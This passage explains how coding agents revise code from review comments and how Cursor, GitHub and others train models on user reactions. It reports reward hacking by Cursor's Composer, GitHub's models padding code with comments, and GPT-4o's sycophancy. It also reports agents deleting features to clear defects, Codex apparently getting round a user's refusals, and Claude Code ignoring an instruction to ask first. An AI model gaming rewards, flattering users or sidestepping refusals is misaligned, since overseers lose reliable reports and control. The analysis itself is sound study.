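A written comment can narrow down what the user disliked, while a single-click flag leaves the agent to guess. *Code Review Agent Benchmark* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pull request for PostHog, an open-source analytics tool, that included a field with a 200-character limit. A reviewer asked for a text field, which has no such limit, because users might run out of space.

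Claude Code's review flagged the same limit but suggested raising it to 400 characters or documenting it. An agent revising the code from this comment didn't switch to a text field. Both comments pointed to the right line and gave much the same reason, so the difference in the revisions came from the change each comment suggested.

Reviewers also write useful comments to ask questions or share information, without requesting a change. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), human reviewers were trying to understand the code in 31% of their comments on human-written code, for example by asking what the author intended, and in 17% of their comments on agent-written code. In another 4% to 6%, they shared project knowledge, such as which existing file to consult.

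Agents seem to need that knowledge. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study by Khelifi and colleagues in which most human interventions on agents' pull requests were guidance, including explanations of the project's conventions and context. An example would be the remark that customers in the spreadsheet go back to 1930.

### From a comment to a new diff

Open-source reviewers used to email their comments and quote the lines they meant, as *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* recounts. Review tools now record the place automatically, and the cycle usually goes like this:

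1. The developer selects some code or a step in a plan and writes a comment.
2. The tool sends the agent the comment, its position and the surrounding code.
3. The agent revises the code or the plan, and may run the tests.
4. The developer reads the new diff, then closes the thread or comments again.

A developer can comment on an edit in VS Code, a pull request on GitHub, or an action or plan in Claude Code. If the agent plans to import a spreadsheet into the live database, the developer can write "use a copy first" on the plan before the agent writes any code.

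### "Handle errors"

Suppose the agent has written this function to import the customers:

```python
def import_customers(rows):
    for row in rows:
        birth_date = parse_date(row["birth_date"])
        save(row["name"], birth_date)
```

If a clerk typed 14/13/87, `parse_date` raises an error because there is no thirteenth month. The import stops with only some of the customers saved. A reviewer comments "handle errors", and the agent changes the loop:

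```python
    for row in rows:
        try:
            birth_date = parse_date(row["birth_date"])
            save(row["name"], birth_date)
        except Exception:
            continue
```

Under a fair reading of "handle errors", the import now runs to the end but drops the customer with the bad date without reporting it. If the database goes down halfway, it also silently drops every customer after that.

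The reviewer could instead have written: "If a birth date can't be parsed, skip the row and return its number and the original text. Any other error should stop the import. Add a test with 14/13/87 in row 2." The agent might then produce this:

```python
def import_customers(rows):
    skipped = []
    for number, row in enumerate(rows, start=1):
        try:
            birth_date = parse_date(row["birth_date"])
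        except ValueError:
            skipped.append((number, row["birth_date"]))
            continue
        save(row["name"], birth_date)
    return skipped
```

Now the company gets a list of dates to correct by hand, and a database failure stops the import. The reviewer can also check the new diff against the comment by confirming that the test expects `[(2, "14/13/87")]`.

Even the precise comment covers only the problems the reviewer thought of. A customer born in 1962 still gets a birth date in 2062, because that date parses without an error. If the spreadsheet library represents an empty cell as `None`, Python raises a different kind of error and the import stops.

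Some experimental evidence supports writing clearer comments. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (2026) gave a small model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, the same code with either the original review comments or rewritten ones. The rewritten comments led to revisions closer to the ones developers had made.

Even a review comment that looks clear can leave it unclear what the reviewer wants. In *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (Alenezi, 2026), an AI agent wrote tests for 12 small faulty programs after seeing only the code and a review comment. Its tests mostly agreed with the study's own, but not for three programs whose comments could be read in more than one way. One comment didn't make clear whether the program should retry after an error that wasn't temporary.

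### Google's forerunner

Models were revising code in response to review comments before today's coding agents existed. *Towards Automating Code Review Activities* (2021) presented one that correctly implemented up to 31% of comments, according to Rahman and colleagues. *Resolving Code Review Comments with Machine Learning* (Frömmgen, Austin and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system that Google later put into daily use.

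Google's system inserts the reviewer's comment into the code at the line it refers to, as if a programmer had written it there. If the file is too long, the system cuts the lines farthest from the comment. The model then predicts an edit and the probability that the edit is right. The programmer who made the change sees the edit only if that probability is high enough, and can apply it with a click.

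In the first version, reviewers didn't see the suggested edit before the author did. Some disliked having a machine interpret their words, partly because they use reviews to teach new engineers. The second version therefore showed reviewers the edit while they typed and let them reject it.

| Share of human reviewers' comments | First version | Second version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model made a confident suggestion | 34.3% | 49.0% |
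| Reviewer let it through | No such step | 33.1% |
| Author opened the suggestion | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| Author applied it | 4.9% | 7.5% |

Reviewers started rewording their comments until the model suggested the edit they wanted, which let them quickly test whether a comment was clear, at least to the model. Because reviewers could reject bad edits, Google lowered its target for the share of correct suggestions from 50% to 40%. The second version also displayed edits more prominently, so reviewers' checking may explain only part of the rise to 7.5%.

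Like newer agents, the model sometimes responded to a comment by adding a "to do" note to fix the problem later, or by deleting the code in question. Google filtered out both kinds of edit, along with edits more than five lines from the comment.

Frömmgen and colleagues don't report how many of the applied edits caused bugs. The 7.5% figure also doesn't mean that the model failed on every other comment, because some comments need a reply rather than an edit, and code authors may fix a typo by hand faster than they can inspect a suggestion.

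Meta later built its own system. Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* that code authors applied the system's patches for 19.7% of actionable comments. Google's 7.5% is a share of all human comments, so the two figures don't show which system was better.

In a randomised trial at Meta, reviews took over 5% longer when reviewers could see the AI's patches, because they stopped to check them. Meta then collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them only to authors, and the slowdown disappeared. Google's reviewers had helped filter out some bad patches, so hiding patches from Meta's reviewers may have saved time but let more bad ones reach authors.

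### How often does the revision do what the comment asked?

Nobody seems to have a good overall figure for the extent to which current coding agents address review comments. *AIDev*, a study of coding agents on GitHub, still listed this as an open question in February 2026.

The benchmark by Zhang and colleagues gives a rough measure of how well an AI follows written comments on code. They collected 481 human comments that asked for something checkable, and had a model write a test for each that failed on the original code and passed after the developers' own fix. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, then revised the code from each comment without seeing the test. Its revisions passed the test for 234 comments, or 49%.

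Its true success rate was probably higher. Some tests accepted only one way of fixing the problem, and most of those in the final set checked for particular text in the code instead of running it, so an agent could fix the problem another way and still fail. But Zhang and colleagues had removed vague and conversational comments, which would have been harder to act on.

A more recent experiment shows how much it can help to tell an AI where a defect is and what the repair should achieve. For *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), Wynter planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests. Most broke a project rule that couldn't be learned from the code alone, such as a ban on printing to the console in one part of the program. In one condition, Claude Code had to review the change and fix any problems. In the other, it received findings from an automatic checker that gave each defect's location and the goal of the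 repair.

| Model | Repaired without findings | Repaired with findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% |

These percentages count only repairs that compiled and kept the feature. The findings resemble precise review comments, but they came from a checker that caught every planted defect, which human reviewers wouldn't do. Agents that received the findings could also make a second attempt. Wynter's company sells the checker, so an independent replication would be valuable.

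In 44 of 125 runs without findings, the largest model eliminated the defect by removing part of the feature, usually by deleting a file the pull request had added. With findings it never did this, but only because the checker also flagged deleted files. When Wynter turned off that check, the model removed the feature in 17 runs. A reviewer who wants to keep a feature may have to say so.

Other repairs broke something less obvious. When given findings, Haiku cleared the defect and kept the added files in 107 runs, but 21 of those repairs didn't compile or lost the feature. The same was true of 5 of 118 such repairs for Sonnet and 9 of 125 for Fable. The agents couldn't compile the code or run tests, so they would probably break less in an ordinary project, where they usually can.

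Vague requests also lead to needless changes. When Wynter asked agents to review pull requests that had no defect, without giving them any findings, they usually edited the code anyway. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), an agent reviewed its own patches for 500 programming tasks. The review repaired 8 patches that had failed their tests and broke 2 that had passed. The agent also changed 86 of the 405 patches that passed both before and after the review, and every such change gives the developer another diff to read.

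### A closed thread is not proof of a fix

After the revision, somebody has to decide whether the comment still applies. A tool could treat it as resolved once the commented line has changed, but then just reformatting the line would count as resolving the comment.

Alenezi gives an example in which a function should accept only positive quantities, and the reviewer points out that it accepts −3. The next revision only changes the formatting. Another rejects negative numbers, including the reviewer's example, but still accepts zero. A third fixes the problem by moving the check into a helper function. Later, someone edits the helper and the program accepts zero again, although nobody has changed the line the reviewer commented on.

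Alenezi built hundreds of short revision histories like this one and compared ways of judging whether faults had been resolved. Treating a changed line as a fix wrongly marked 73% of the remaining faults as resolved. Rerunning only the reviewer's example after each relevant change cut this to 37%, and adding two more tests cut it to 11%. With the same three tests but no further checks after the first pass, the figure was 30%.

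The percentages depend on how many partial fixes and later relapses Alenezi put into the histories, so they don't show how often real threads close too early. But the import function could easily go wrong in the same way. Its test with 14/13/87 would pass and the reviewer would close the thread, even though an empty cell could still stop the import.

### From one comment to a lasting rule

Developers get tired of repeating the same comment, so coding tools offer ways to save it. A project can have an instruction file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent reads before it starts work. Some tools also have a memory, such as Claude Code's Auto Memory, which collects notes about a developer's preferences and loads them in later sessions.

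Both methods add text to what the model reads, so the model can still overlook a rule or misjudge when it applies. The added text also costs money to process. Wynter cites a study by Gloaguen and colleagues in which instruction files made agents over 20% more expensive to run without generally improving their success, even though the agents followed the instructions.

Saved rules can also go out of date. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) reports a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, nine of whom named outdated or incorrect context as a leading concern. A rule can also be wrong from the start if it leaves out the reason for the original comment. "Years from 30 up mean the 1900s" is right for the customers' birth dates, but if the agent applies it to policy expiry dates, a policy that runs until 2035 will appear to have ended in 1935. Keeping the words "customers in this file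 go back to 1930" would show where the rule stops applying.

Rules from different people can also conflict. One developer may save "skip rows with bad data" and another "stop at the first error", and the agent has to choose. If a rule must always hold, a test or a setting outside the model is safer than a sentence in a file.

### Hedwig learns when to ask

Shukla and colleagues built the coding agent Hedwig to infer from a developer's behaviour how much supervision they want. It separates firm limits from advice. When a developer writes "never write to files under config/prod/", Hedwig turns this into a hard constraint, which its program enforces regardless of the model's output. "Reuse existing validation helpers" becomes guidance, which Hedwig adds to the prompt when it seems relevant. Before saving a rule, Hedwig shows the developer how it has classified the rule.

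A separate part of the program decides when to ask for approval. It describes each proposed action by 13 numbers, including the size of the diff, how risky that kind of change is, and how often the developer has approved or denied similar actions. It combines these into a score between 0 and 1, using the same kind of curve as Platt scaling but with a separate weight for each number. Hedwig adjusts the weights after every decision. In one demonstration, actions scoring above 0.90 ran silently, those between 0.20 and 0.90 ran with a note for later inspection, and only those below 0.20 required approval. If the score is a fair estimate of the chance of approval, an action that the developer would probably refuse could still run without approval.

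Shukla and colleagues compared Hedwig with Claude Code on two small tasks involving 11 file changes. They invented two developers, one cautious and one permissive. Hedwig learned from simulated decisions by each developer, while Claude Code received their preferences as written rules. Another model judged which changes required asking the developer a question.

| | Cautious developer | Permissive developer |
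| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions needed | 4 | 0 |
| Hedwig | Asked 6, including all 4 | Asked 4 |
| Claude Code with written rules | Asked 2, both needed | Asked 0 |

Claude Code changed two function signatures without asking, although its instruction file required it to ask first. Hedwig caught both changes but interrupted the permissive developer too often. This was a single run with no real users, so it illustrates the trade-off between catching changes and interrupting developers but can't show which tool is better.

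One result suggests that the learning needs more work. Training on the cautious developer, who refused risky kinds of change, moved the weight on risk in the direction that Shukla and colleagues define as favouring automatic approval. Training on the permissive developer moved it the other way. Either the paper contains a sign error, or the program learned something odd from so few decisions.

Hedwig also treats approvals as evidence of trust. If a developer approves five changes to a utility file, Hedwig becomes less likely to ask about that file in later sessions, even if the developer was tired when approving them. However, Hedwig records how carefully the developer reviews changes, which might help distinguish approvals based on trust from those given out of fatigue. A developer can also withdraw trust from one area, such as changes to an API, without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has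 learned.

### Refusing an action or an approach

A refusal can be even harder to interpret than an approval. If a developer stops the agent from importing a spreadsheet at 4 p.m., they may object to imports in general, to importing into this database, or only to running the job while colleagues are using the system. One refusal is not enough evidence for a tool to save the rule "never import data."

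An agent can also learn too little. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while debugging with it. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The practitioner felt it had found a way around the refusals, and couldn't tell whether the new method respected them.

When a developer refuses an action, the agent is often right to look for another way to finish the task. If it isn't allowed to read a password file, for example, it may be able to use made-up test data. But if it looks for the same password in an old log, it obeys the refusal while defeating its purpose. Salerno and colleagues therefore want tools to distinguish refusing one action ("don't read this file") from ruling out an approach ("don't do anything that needs my password").

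A developer can already make this distinction in a comment, if they take the time to write one. A tool could make it easier by offering both answers when someone clicks "no", and by showing the rule it plans to save, as Hedwig does.

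## How do users' reactions change the model?

A user's reaction changes the model only if the company collects it and uses it to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine what the model writes. Cursor has done this several times a day with reactions to its completions and its agent. GitHub has relied more on volunteers and automatic graders, and has mostly used customers' reactions to choose between finished models. Both companies report higher acceptance rates, but they measured their own products, and neither reports whether the accepted code was correct.

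### Changes that leave the weights alone

Many user reactions change how a tool behaves without changing its model. If a developer saves "customers in this file go back to 1930" in AGENTS.md, the agent reads that sentence in later sessions, but the model's weights stay the same. Deleting the sentence removes its effect. Hedwig learned from developers' approvals by adjusting a small scoring program that runs beside the language model. A filter that hides unwanted completions is also separate from the model that writes them.

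Once a company has changed a model's weights through training, everyone who uses that model gets the new behaviour in every project, and nobody can undo the change by editing a file.

Some developers complained that Copilot's next edit suggestions, which propose changes to code the developer has already written, appeared too readily. In response, GitHub changed the product by adjusting the thresholds for showing a suggestion. It also changed the model's weights by adding training examples in which the right response was to suggest nothing.

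### From a keypress to training data

If a developer with an individual Copilot plan accepts the faulty date line, GitHub may log the suggestion, the code around the cursor and whether the developer accepted or modified the text. It may also log comments, documentation, file names, the repository's structure and how the developer moves around it.

GitHub may train on this record unless the developer has opted out, and opting out stops collection only from then on. GitHub doesn't train on private repositories in storage, but if the developer uses Copilot inside one, the snippets Copilot processes can become training data. In the UK and the European Economic Area, GitHub relies on "legitimate interest", a legal basis that doesn't require asking users first.

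Next, GitHub uses filters to detect and remove sensitive data, and it removes identifying details where it can. Filters can miss sensitive data, as Cursor's users learned in autumn 2026. According to Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident*, an attacker used a key that Cursor had issued to an outside vendor to steal records of agent sessions kept for training. A few of the records still contained login credentials, which the attacker used to reach some of the online tools that Cursor uses. The attacker later put a malicious copy of the Claude Code extension in Cursor's marketplace, and up to 5,000 users may have received it.

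Cursor says the theft exposed sessions from fewer than 0.05% of the users who weren't using Privacy Mode, the setting that keeps a user's prompts and code out of training.

### A reward that makes silence worthwhile

A filtered record still contains only an event, such as "accepted", which the company has to turn into a reward. Cursor's completion system, Tab, is an example of how much the choice of reward matters. Tab predicts what the developer will do next, and in September 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day.

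If an acceptance earned 1 and everything else earned 0, training would never favour silence, because even a suggestion with a 1% chance of acceptance would have a positive expected reward. Showing a bad suggestion has to cost something. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate a simple way to set that cost. (RL is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries actions and training makes the well-rewarded ones more common.)

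Let t be the lowest chance of acceptance at which the company wants a suggestion to appear. An accepted suggestion earns 1 − t, a rejected one earns −t, and silence earns 0. If the developer will accept with probability p, then showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

p × (1 − t) + (1 − p) × (−t) = p − t

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so a model that maximises its reward will make suggestions only above that threshold.

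Cursor's example uses t = 0.25, so the reward is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion and −0.25 for a rejected one, and one acceptance offsets three rejections. The expected reward is 0.15 for a suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance and −0.15 for one with a 10% chance.

The company has to choose t, and one way is to use Mozannar and colleagues' formula for P*. In the earlier example, the formula gave a threshold of 20%, so the matching rewards would be 0.8 and −0.2.

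This reward, like a filter trained on acceptance, does not measure correctness, so the faulty date line gets the same reward as a correct line that developers accept just as often.

Cursor's actual reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and the possibility of jumping to other places in the code and showing more suggestions there. Tab doesn't have to report p, the chance of acceptance. Jackson and colleagues presume that the model learns to represent p internally, or at least whether it exceeds the threshold.

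### How the reward changes the weights

A policy is a model's way of choosing actions. For Tab, an action is a particular suggestion or silence, and the policy gives each possible action a probability. The policy gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to raise the average reward:

policy gradient = average of R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here s is the state of the developer's code, a is the action the model took, π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action, and R is the reward it earned. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. A positive reward moves the weights in that direction, a negative reward moves them in the opposite direction, and a larger reward moves them further.

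If Tab shows a certain kind of suggestion in 50 of 100 similar moments and developers accept 20 of them, the total reward is 20 × 0.75 − 30 × 0.25 = 7.5, and training makes such suggestions more common. If developers accept only 5, the total is −7.5, and the suggestions become rarer.

A model can learn from users' reactions without anyone writing down the right answer. But individual reactions are noisy, since a developer might reject a good suggestion because a phone call interrupted them, so training needs a large number of reactions.

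The reactions also have to be to the current model's suggestions, because the formula weights each action by how often the model being trained would choose it. Suppose last week's model showed a particular suggestion in 80% of cases and today's model shows it in 20%. Last week's records contain four times too many reactions to that suggestion, so training on them would mostly correct a behavior the model has largely stopped.

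A company can reweight old records if it stored the old model's probabilities. The records would still contain no reactions to suggestions that only the new model makes.

Cursor has to keep giving users new versions of the model to collect "on-policy" data, which is data from the current model. In September 2025, the company needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) and collect the data for the next training step. A developer might use several versions of Tab in one working day, which probably makes it harder to learn how reliable Tab is.

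### Fewer suggestions, about as many accepted

The Tab model that Cursor trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. If both figures are relative changes, the number of accepted suggestions barely moved:

0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01

Suppose developers accepted 30 of the old model's 100 suggestions. The new model would make 79, and developers would again accept about 30. They would reject 49 instead of 70, which is roughly 30% fewer unwanted interruptions. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than "28% higher" might suggest to someone who hadn't noticed the drop in suggestions.

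Cursor doesn't say how it compared the two models. It also doesn't give the old acceptance rate, so 30% is only an illustration.

### Training an agent on live use

Companies usually train coding agents in simulated environments, where the agent works on a copy of a project and automatic tests can check the result. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the agent is not. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how Cursor began training its agent model, Composer, on the reactions of real users in early 2026. The cycle has five steps:

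1. Cursor releases a version of Composer, and the editor records how users respond to its work.
2. The company collects billions of tokens of use and converts the responses into rewards.
3. It calculates how to adjust the weights and makes the changes.
4. It runs the new version through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to catch anything that has become worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

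All this takes about five hours, so nearly all the data comes from the current model.

Cursor reported results for Composer 1.5 from A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. The agent's edits persisted in the codebase 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and delays fell by 10.3%.

The first two changes are small if the percentages are relative. If 80% of edits had persisted before, about 82% would persist now. In the Google chat records studied by Nam and colleagues, about 7% of messages were negative. A 3.13% reduction would lower that to 6.8%, or about one fewer negative message in every 450. Cursor doesn't report how many people took part or how uncertain the estimates are, although with so many users even a small difference could be reliable.

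Persistence is a better sign of quality than acceptance because the developer has had some time to run the code. But at the time, Composer usually received feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If the date bug surfaces two months later, training will already have used the reward for the faulty line, and Cursor will have replaced that version of the model many times. Fast cycles keep the data on-policy, but they are better at correcting mistakes that users notice quickly.

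Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but will judge a finished result instead of one edit. Cursor had to fix the reward after Composer learned to exploit it.

Cursor later trained another model, Grok 4.5, jointly with SpaceXAI on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, which let the model learn from developers' interactions with agents as well as from existing software. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Moon reported in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor* (2026). The product became Grok Build in November, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.

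### GitHub's volunteers, graders and trials

GitHub took a slower approach with its next-edit model, first training it on the company's own pull requests, which seemed suitable because a diff records edits. The resulting model edited too little. It tended to leave unfinished code alone, often made no changes at all, and performed worse than an ordinary language model.

Pull requests show the final state of a change but not the order of the edits or the attempts the developer abandoned. They also contain almost no examples of when it was right to leave the code alone. GitHub therefore recorded editing sessions from volunteers inside the company and trained the model to imitate them. A small set of carefully chosen sessions worked better than a larger, less curated one.

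Imitation teaches a model what good edits look like but not what makes an edit bad. GitHub next used reinforcement learning, with rewards from a large reasoning model that graded each suggestion against written criteria and on how easy the diff would be to read. GitHub's staff regularly examined the outputs and updated the criteria when they found new kinds of unhelpful edits.

GitHub trains dozens of candidate models a month. It tests them first on fixed test cases, then with its own and Microsoft's engineers, and finally looks at customers' reactions by putting the most promising candidates in A/B tests with a small share of users. In the summer of 2025, it tried nearly thirty candidates, but none was good enough to replace the model from May.

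The table compares each release that year with the one before it. The last column is the product of the first two changes, assuming both are relative.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Rate of hiding suggestions | Accepted suggestions (implied) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April | +17.9% | +10.0% | −17.5% | +30% |
| May | −18.8% | +23.2% | −20.0% | 0% |
| November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −25.6% | −4% |

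Only the April model seems to have led developers to accept more suggestions. The other two, like Cursor's Tab, had higher acceptance rates but made fewer suggestions. The November model may have reduced the number of suggestions developers accepted, though it was faster and its suggestions may have been more useful.

GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains why the company stopped concentrating on the acceptance rate for ordinary completions. GitHub originally aimed for the highest rate possible in Copilot, which could favour many short, simple suggestions. It now also counts the characters that developers accept and keep, so keeping a long suggestion counts for more than keeping a single word. Its newer completion model increased this measure by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%.

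GitHub trained that model on code from nearly 10 million repositories, then on examples of filling in missing code. Finally, it used reinforcement learning to reward the model for valid code, relevance and reducing the developer's work.

Running the code would be a more direct check, but a completion is often a fragment that can't run by itself. Researchers therefore often reward completions for resembling existing code, according to *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026). For whole programs, the paper recommends tests as the main reward. It describes one method that adds a reward for good reasoning only after the code has passed its tests. A company could likewise add a reward for users' approval only when the code passes its tests.

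GitHub has since moved closer to Cursor's approach. It began training on interaction data from Microsoft's employees, and reports that acceptance rates rose in several programming languages. It extended the training to individual customers' data in April 2026, but didn't explain in its announcement how it turns an acceptance or a thumbs-down into a training signal.

### Learning from a written correction

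A click gives one number for a whole suggestion, and an agent's session may contain hundreds of actions. If the session ends well, a single reward for all of it barely reflects a mistake in the middle. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* (May 2026) describes a way to correct only the part that went wrong.

In Cursor's example, the agent tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, receives the error "Tool not found", and continues with valid calls. During training, Cursor returns to the faulty turn and inserts a hint that lists the available tools. With the hint in context, the same model assigns a lower probability to the nonexistent tool and a higher one to a valid tool.

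The model with the hint is the "teacher" and the model without it is the "student". Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, for that turn only. The model should then behave in similar situations as though it had seen the hint. Cursor also used this method for coding style and communication, but doesn't report how much of Composer 2.5's improvement came from it, or whether any hints came from users' comments.

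Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, used people's own words as the hint. After an assistant answers, the user's next message often explains what was wrong. The researchers show the model that message and recalculate the probability of each token in the original answer. Each token then gets its own score, called an advantage:

advantage = log (probability with the user's message / probability without it)

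The developer might reply to the query that was open to SQL injection with, "This crashes for O'Brien. Use a placeholder for the surname." If the model originally gave the quotation mark after `surname =` a probability of 0.8, and gives it 0.1 when the reply is added to its context, the advantage is log(0.1 / 0.8), or about −2.1, so training makes that choice less likely. The probability of `SELECT` is the same with or without the reply, so its advantage is zero. These advantages replace R in the policy gradient, so a single comment can correct one part of an answer without changing the rest.

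Kleine Buening and colleagues trained several small open models on 14,000 real conversations chosen for signs of feedback, such as complaints and requests for revision. They also trained on an unselected sample of the same size. The scores below are percentages on two standard tests, before and after training.

| Model | Conversations | General chat | Hard maths and coding questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
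| Qwen3-8B | Selected | 49.3 → 51.9 | 14.0 → 15.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | Unselected | 49.3 → 50.7 | 14.0 → 13.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Selected | 37.9 → 46.1 | 9.0 → 7.8 |

Chat scores rose in all three cases, but maths and coding improved only for the larger model trained on selected conversations, and the smallest model got slightly worse at hard problems. The method can evidently extract something useful from ordinary complaints, but there is little evidence that it improves coding.

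The conversations were also off-policy, because older OpenAI models had written the answers. Training Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers alone cut its chat score to 18.9, so the gains came from the users' replies. In a separate experiment with simulated users, the method adapted a model to one user's preferred writing style within a few dozen exchanges.

Such training depends on the model already understanding the comment. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, developed the general method for feedback such as error messages from running code, which have a fairly standard form. A comment such as "Handle errors" is harder to interpret. If the model reads it as a request to silently skip every bad row, training will teach it to do that. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that this training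 does not make the teacher better at interpreting feedback, which limits what the student can learn.

### What an edit can teach

Most developers who fix a suggestion never explain why. They just change the code, and the edit itself can become training data. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that one edit can provide three different signals. Suppose the developer replaces the quotation marks in the query with a placeholder:

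- The edited code can be an example to imitate. This works well if the edit is close to the best answer, and badly if the developer fixed only part of the problem.
- The two versions can form a preference pair, with the edited one marked as better. This doesn't assume that the edit is perfect.
- The amount of editing can be a cost, so that training favours code that users leave alone.

Each signal has different weaknesses, so the researchers trained separate models on them, then chose among the models based on how much new users edited. The combination did better overall than any single signal, but the tests used simulated users and writing tasks, not code.

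The amount of editing could be especially misleading for code. Fixing the injectable query takes a few characters, whereas renaming a variable throughout a file might take hundreds. If a developer accepts the date line unchanged, the amount of editing is recorded as zero.

Edits can also be wrong. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a study of clinicians' changes to AI-written medical documentation, warns against treating every edit as a correct answer. A developer could stop the O'Brien crash by deleting apostrophes from the search text. The program would then search for OBrien and find no match, and a model trained to imitate that edit would learn the same mistake.

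## What goes wrong when a model learns from its users' approval?

Suppose a coding assistant makes 1,000 suggestions, of which 800 are right. Developers accept 90% of the right ones (720) and 60% of the wrong ones (120). About 14% of the accepted suggestions (120 of 840) are wrong, but the log records all 840 as "accepted".

Now suppose the company trains the model on that log with Cursor's example rewards, 0.75 for an acceptance and −0.25 for a rejection. A wrong suggestion earns an average of

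0.6 × 0.75 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.35

The model gets a reward of 0 for showing nothing, so training favours showing the wrong suggestion. It would favour showing nothing only if developers accepted fewer than a quarter of wrong suggestions.

A correct suggestion gets a reward of 0.65, so training still favors correct code. But the average reward can rise either because the model makes fewer mistakes or because its mistakes become harder to notice. The table compares a model that makes half as many mistakes as before with one that makes the same number, but whose mistakes look as convincing as correct code.

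| | Original model | Half the errors fixed | Same errors, more convincing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right suggestions | 800 | 900 | 800 |
| Accepted suggestions | 840 | 870 | 900 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 120 | 60 | 180 |
| Average reward | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.65 |

The model with convincing errors has the highest acceptance rate and reward, but developers accept three times as much wrong code from it as from the model with fewer errors. A company that looked only at acceptance would mistakenly release the model with convincing errors.

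These percentages are invented, and in real training it may be easier for a model to learn to fix errors than to disguise them. But companies have already seen reward hacking, in which models raise their reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure.

### How Composer avoided penalties

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases from Cursor's live training of its agent, Composer. The first involved tool calls, which Composer uses to read files or run commands. Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it would probably fail, because a discarded example could never bring a penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls and treating them as negative examples.

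In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made. Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. This problem was harder to spot than a broken tool call, because a question is often the right response to an ambiguous prompt. But the reward function never stopped favoring more questions, and the share of responses with edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the fall in its monitoring and changed the reward function, though it doesn't say how.

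GitHub had a similar problem with completions. An early version of its reinforcement learning favoured longer completions too strongly, and the model padded its code with comments. GitHub responded by penalising unnecessary comments.

Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in live training than in simulation because real users want to finish their work, so each attempted hack works like a bug report. That is plausible for the cases above, since developers notice when an agent stops editing or a completion is full of comments, but they don't complain about a date line that looks correct.

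### Thumbs ratings and the GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considered these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

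OpenAI doesn't blame the ratings alone. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI called this an early assessment and didn't report an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward.

Users' approval also affected the decision to release the model. OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later said this was "the wrong call". The A/B test wasn't an independent check on a model trained to please users, because it measured whether the model pleased them.

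OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B test results were good.

The same bias could affect coding. A developer might ask whether it is safe to paste a surname straight into a database query, "since only staff use this page". An assistant that agrees may well get a better rating than one that insists on rewriting the query.

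It is harder to say how much of a model's sycophancy comes from training on people's preferences. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes most of the evidence as observational. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, usually trains a second model to predict people's ratings and then uses its predictions as the reward.) The paper traces how biased comparisons lead to a biased reward and then to a more sycophantic model. It proposes a correction that stops training from increasing agreement with the user while changing the resulting model as little as possible. This could help with the question about the surname, but it wouldn't help with the date line, where the user hasn't expressed an opinion.

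### More hearts, less help

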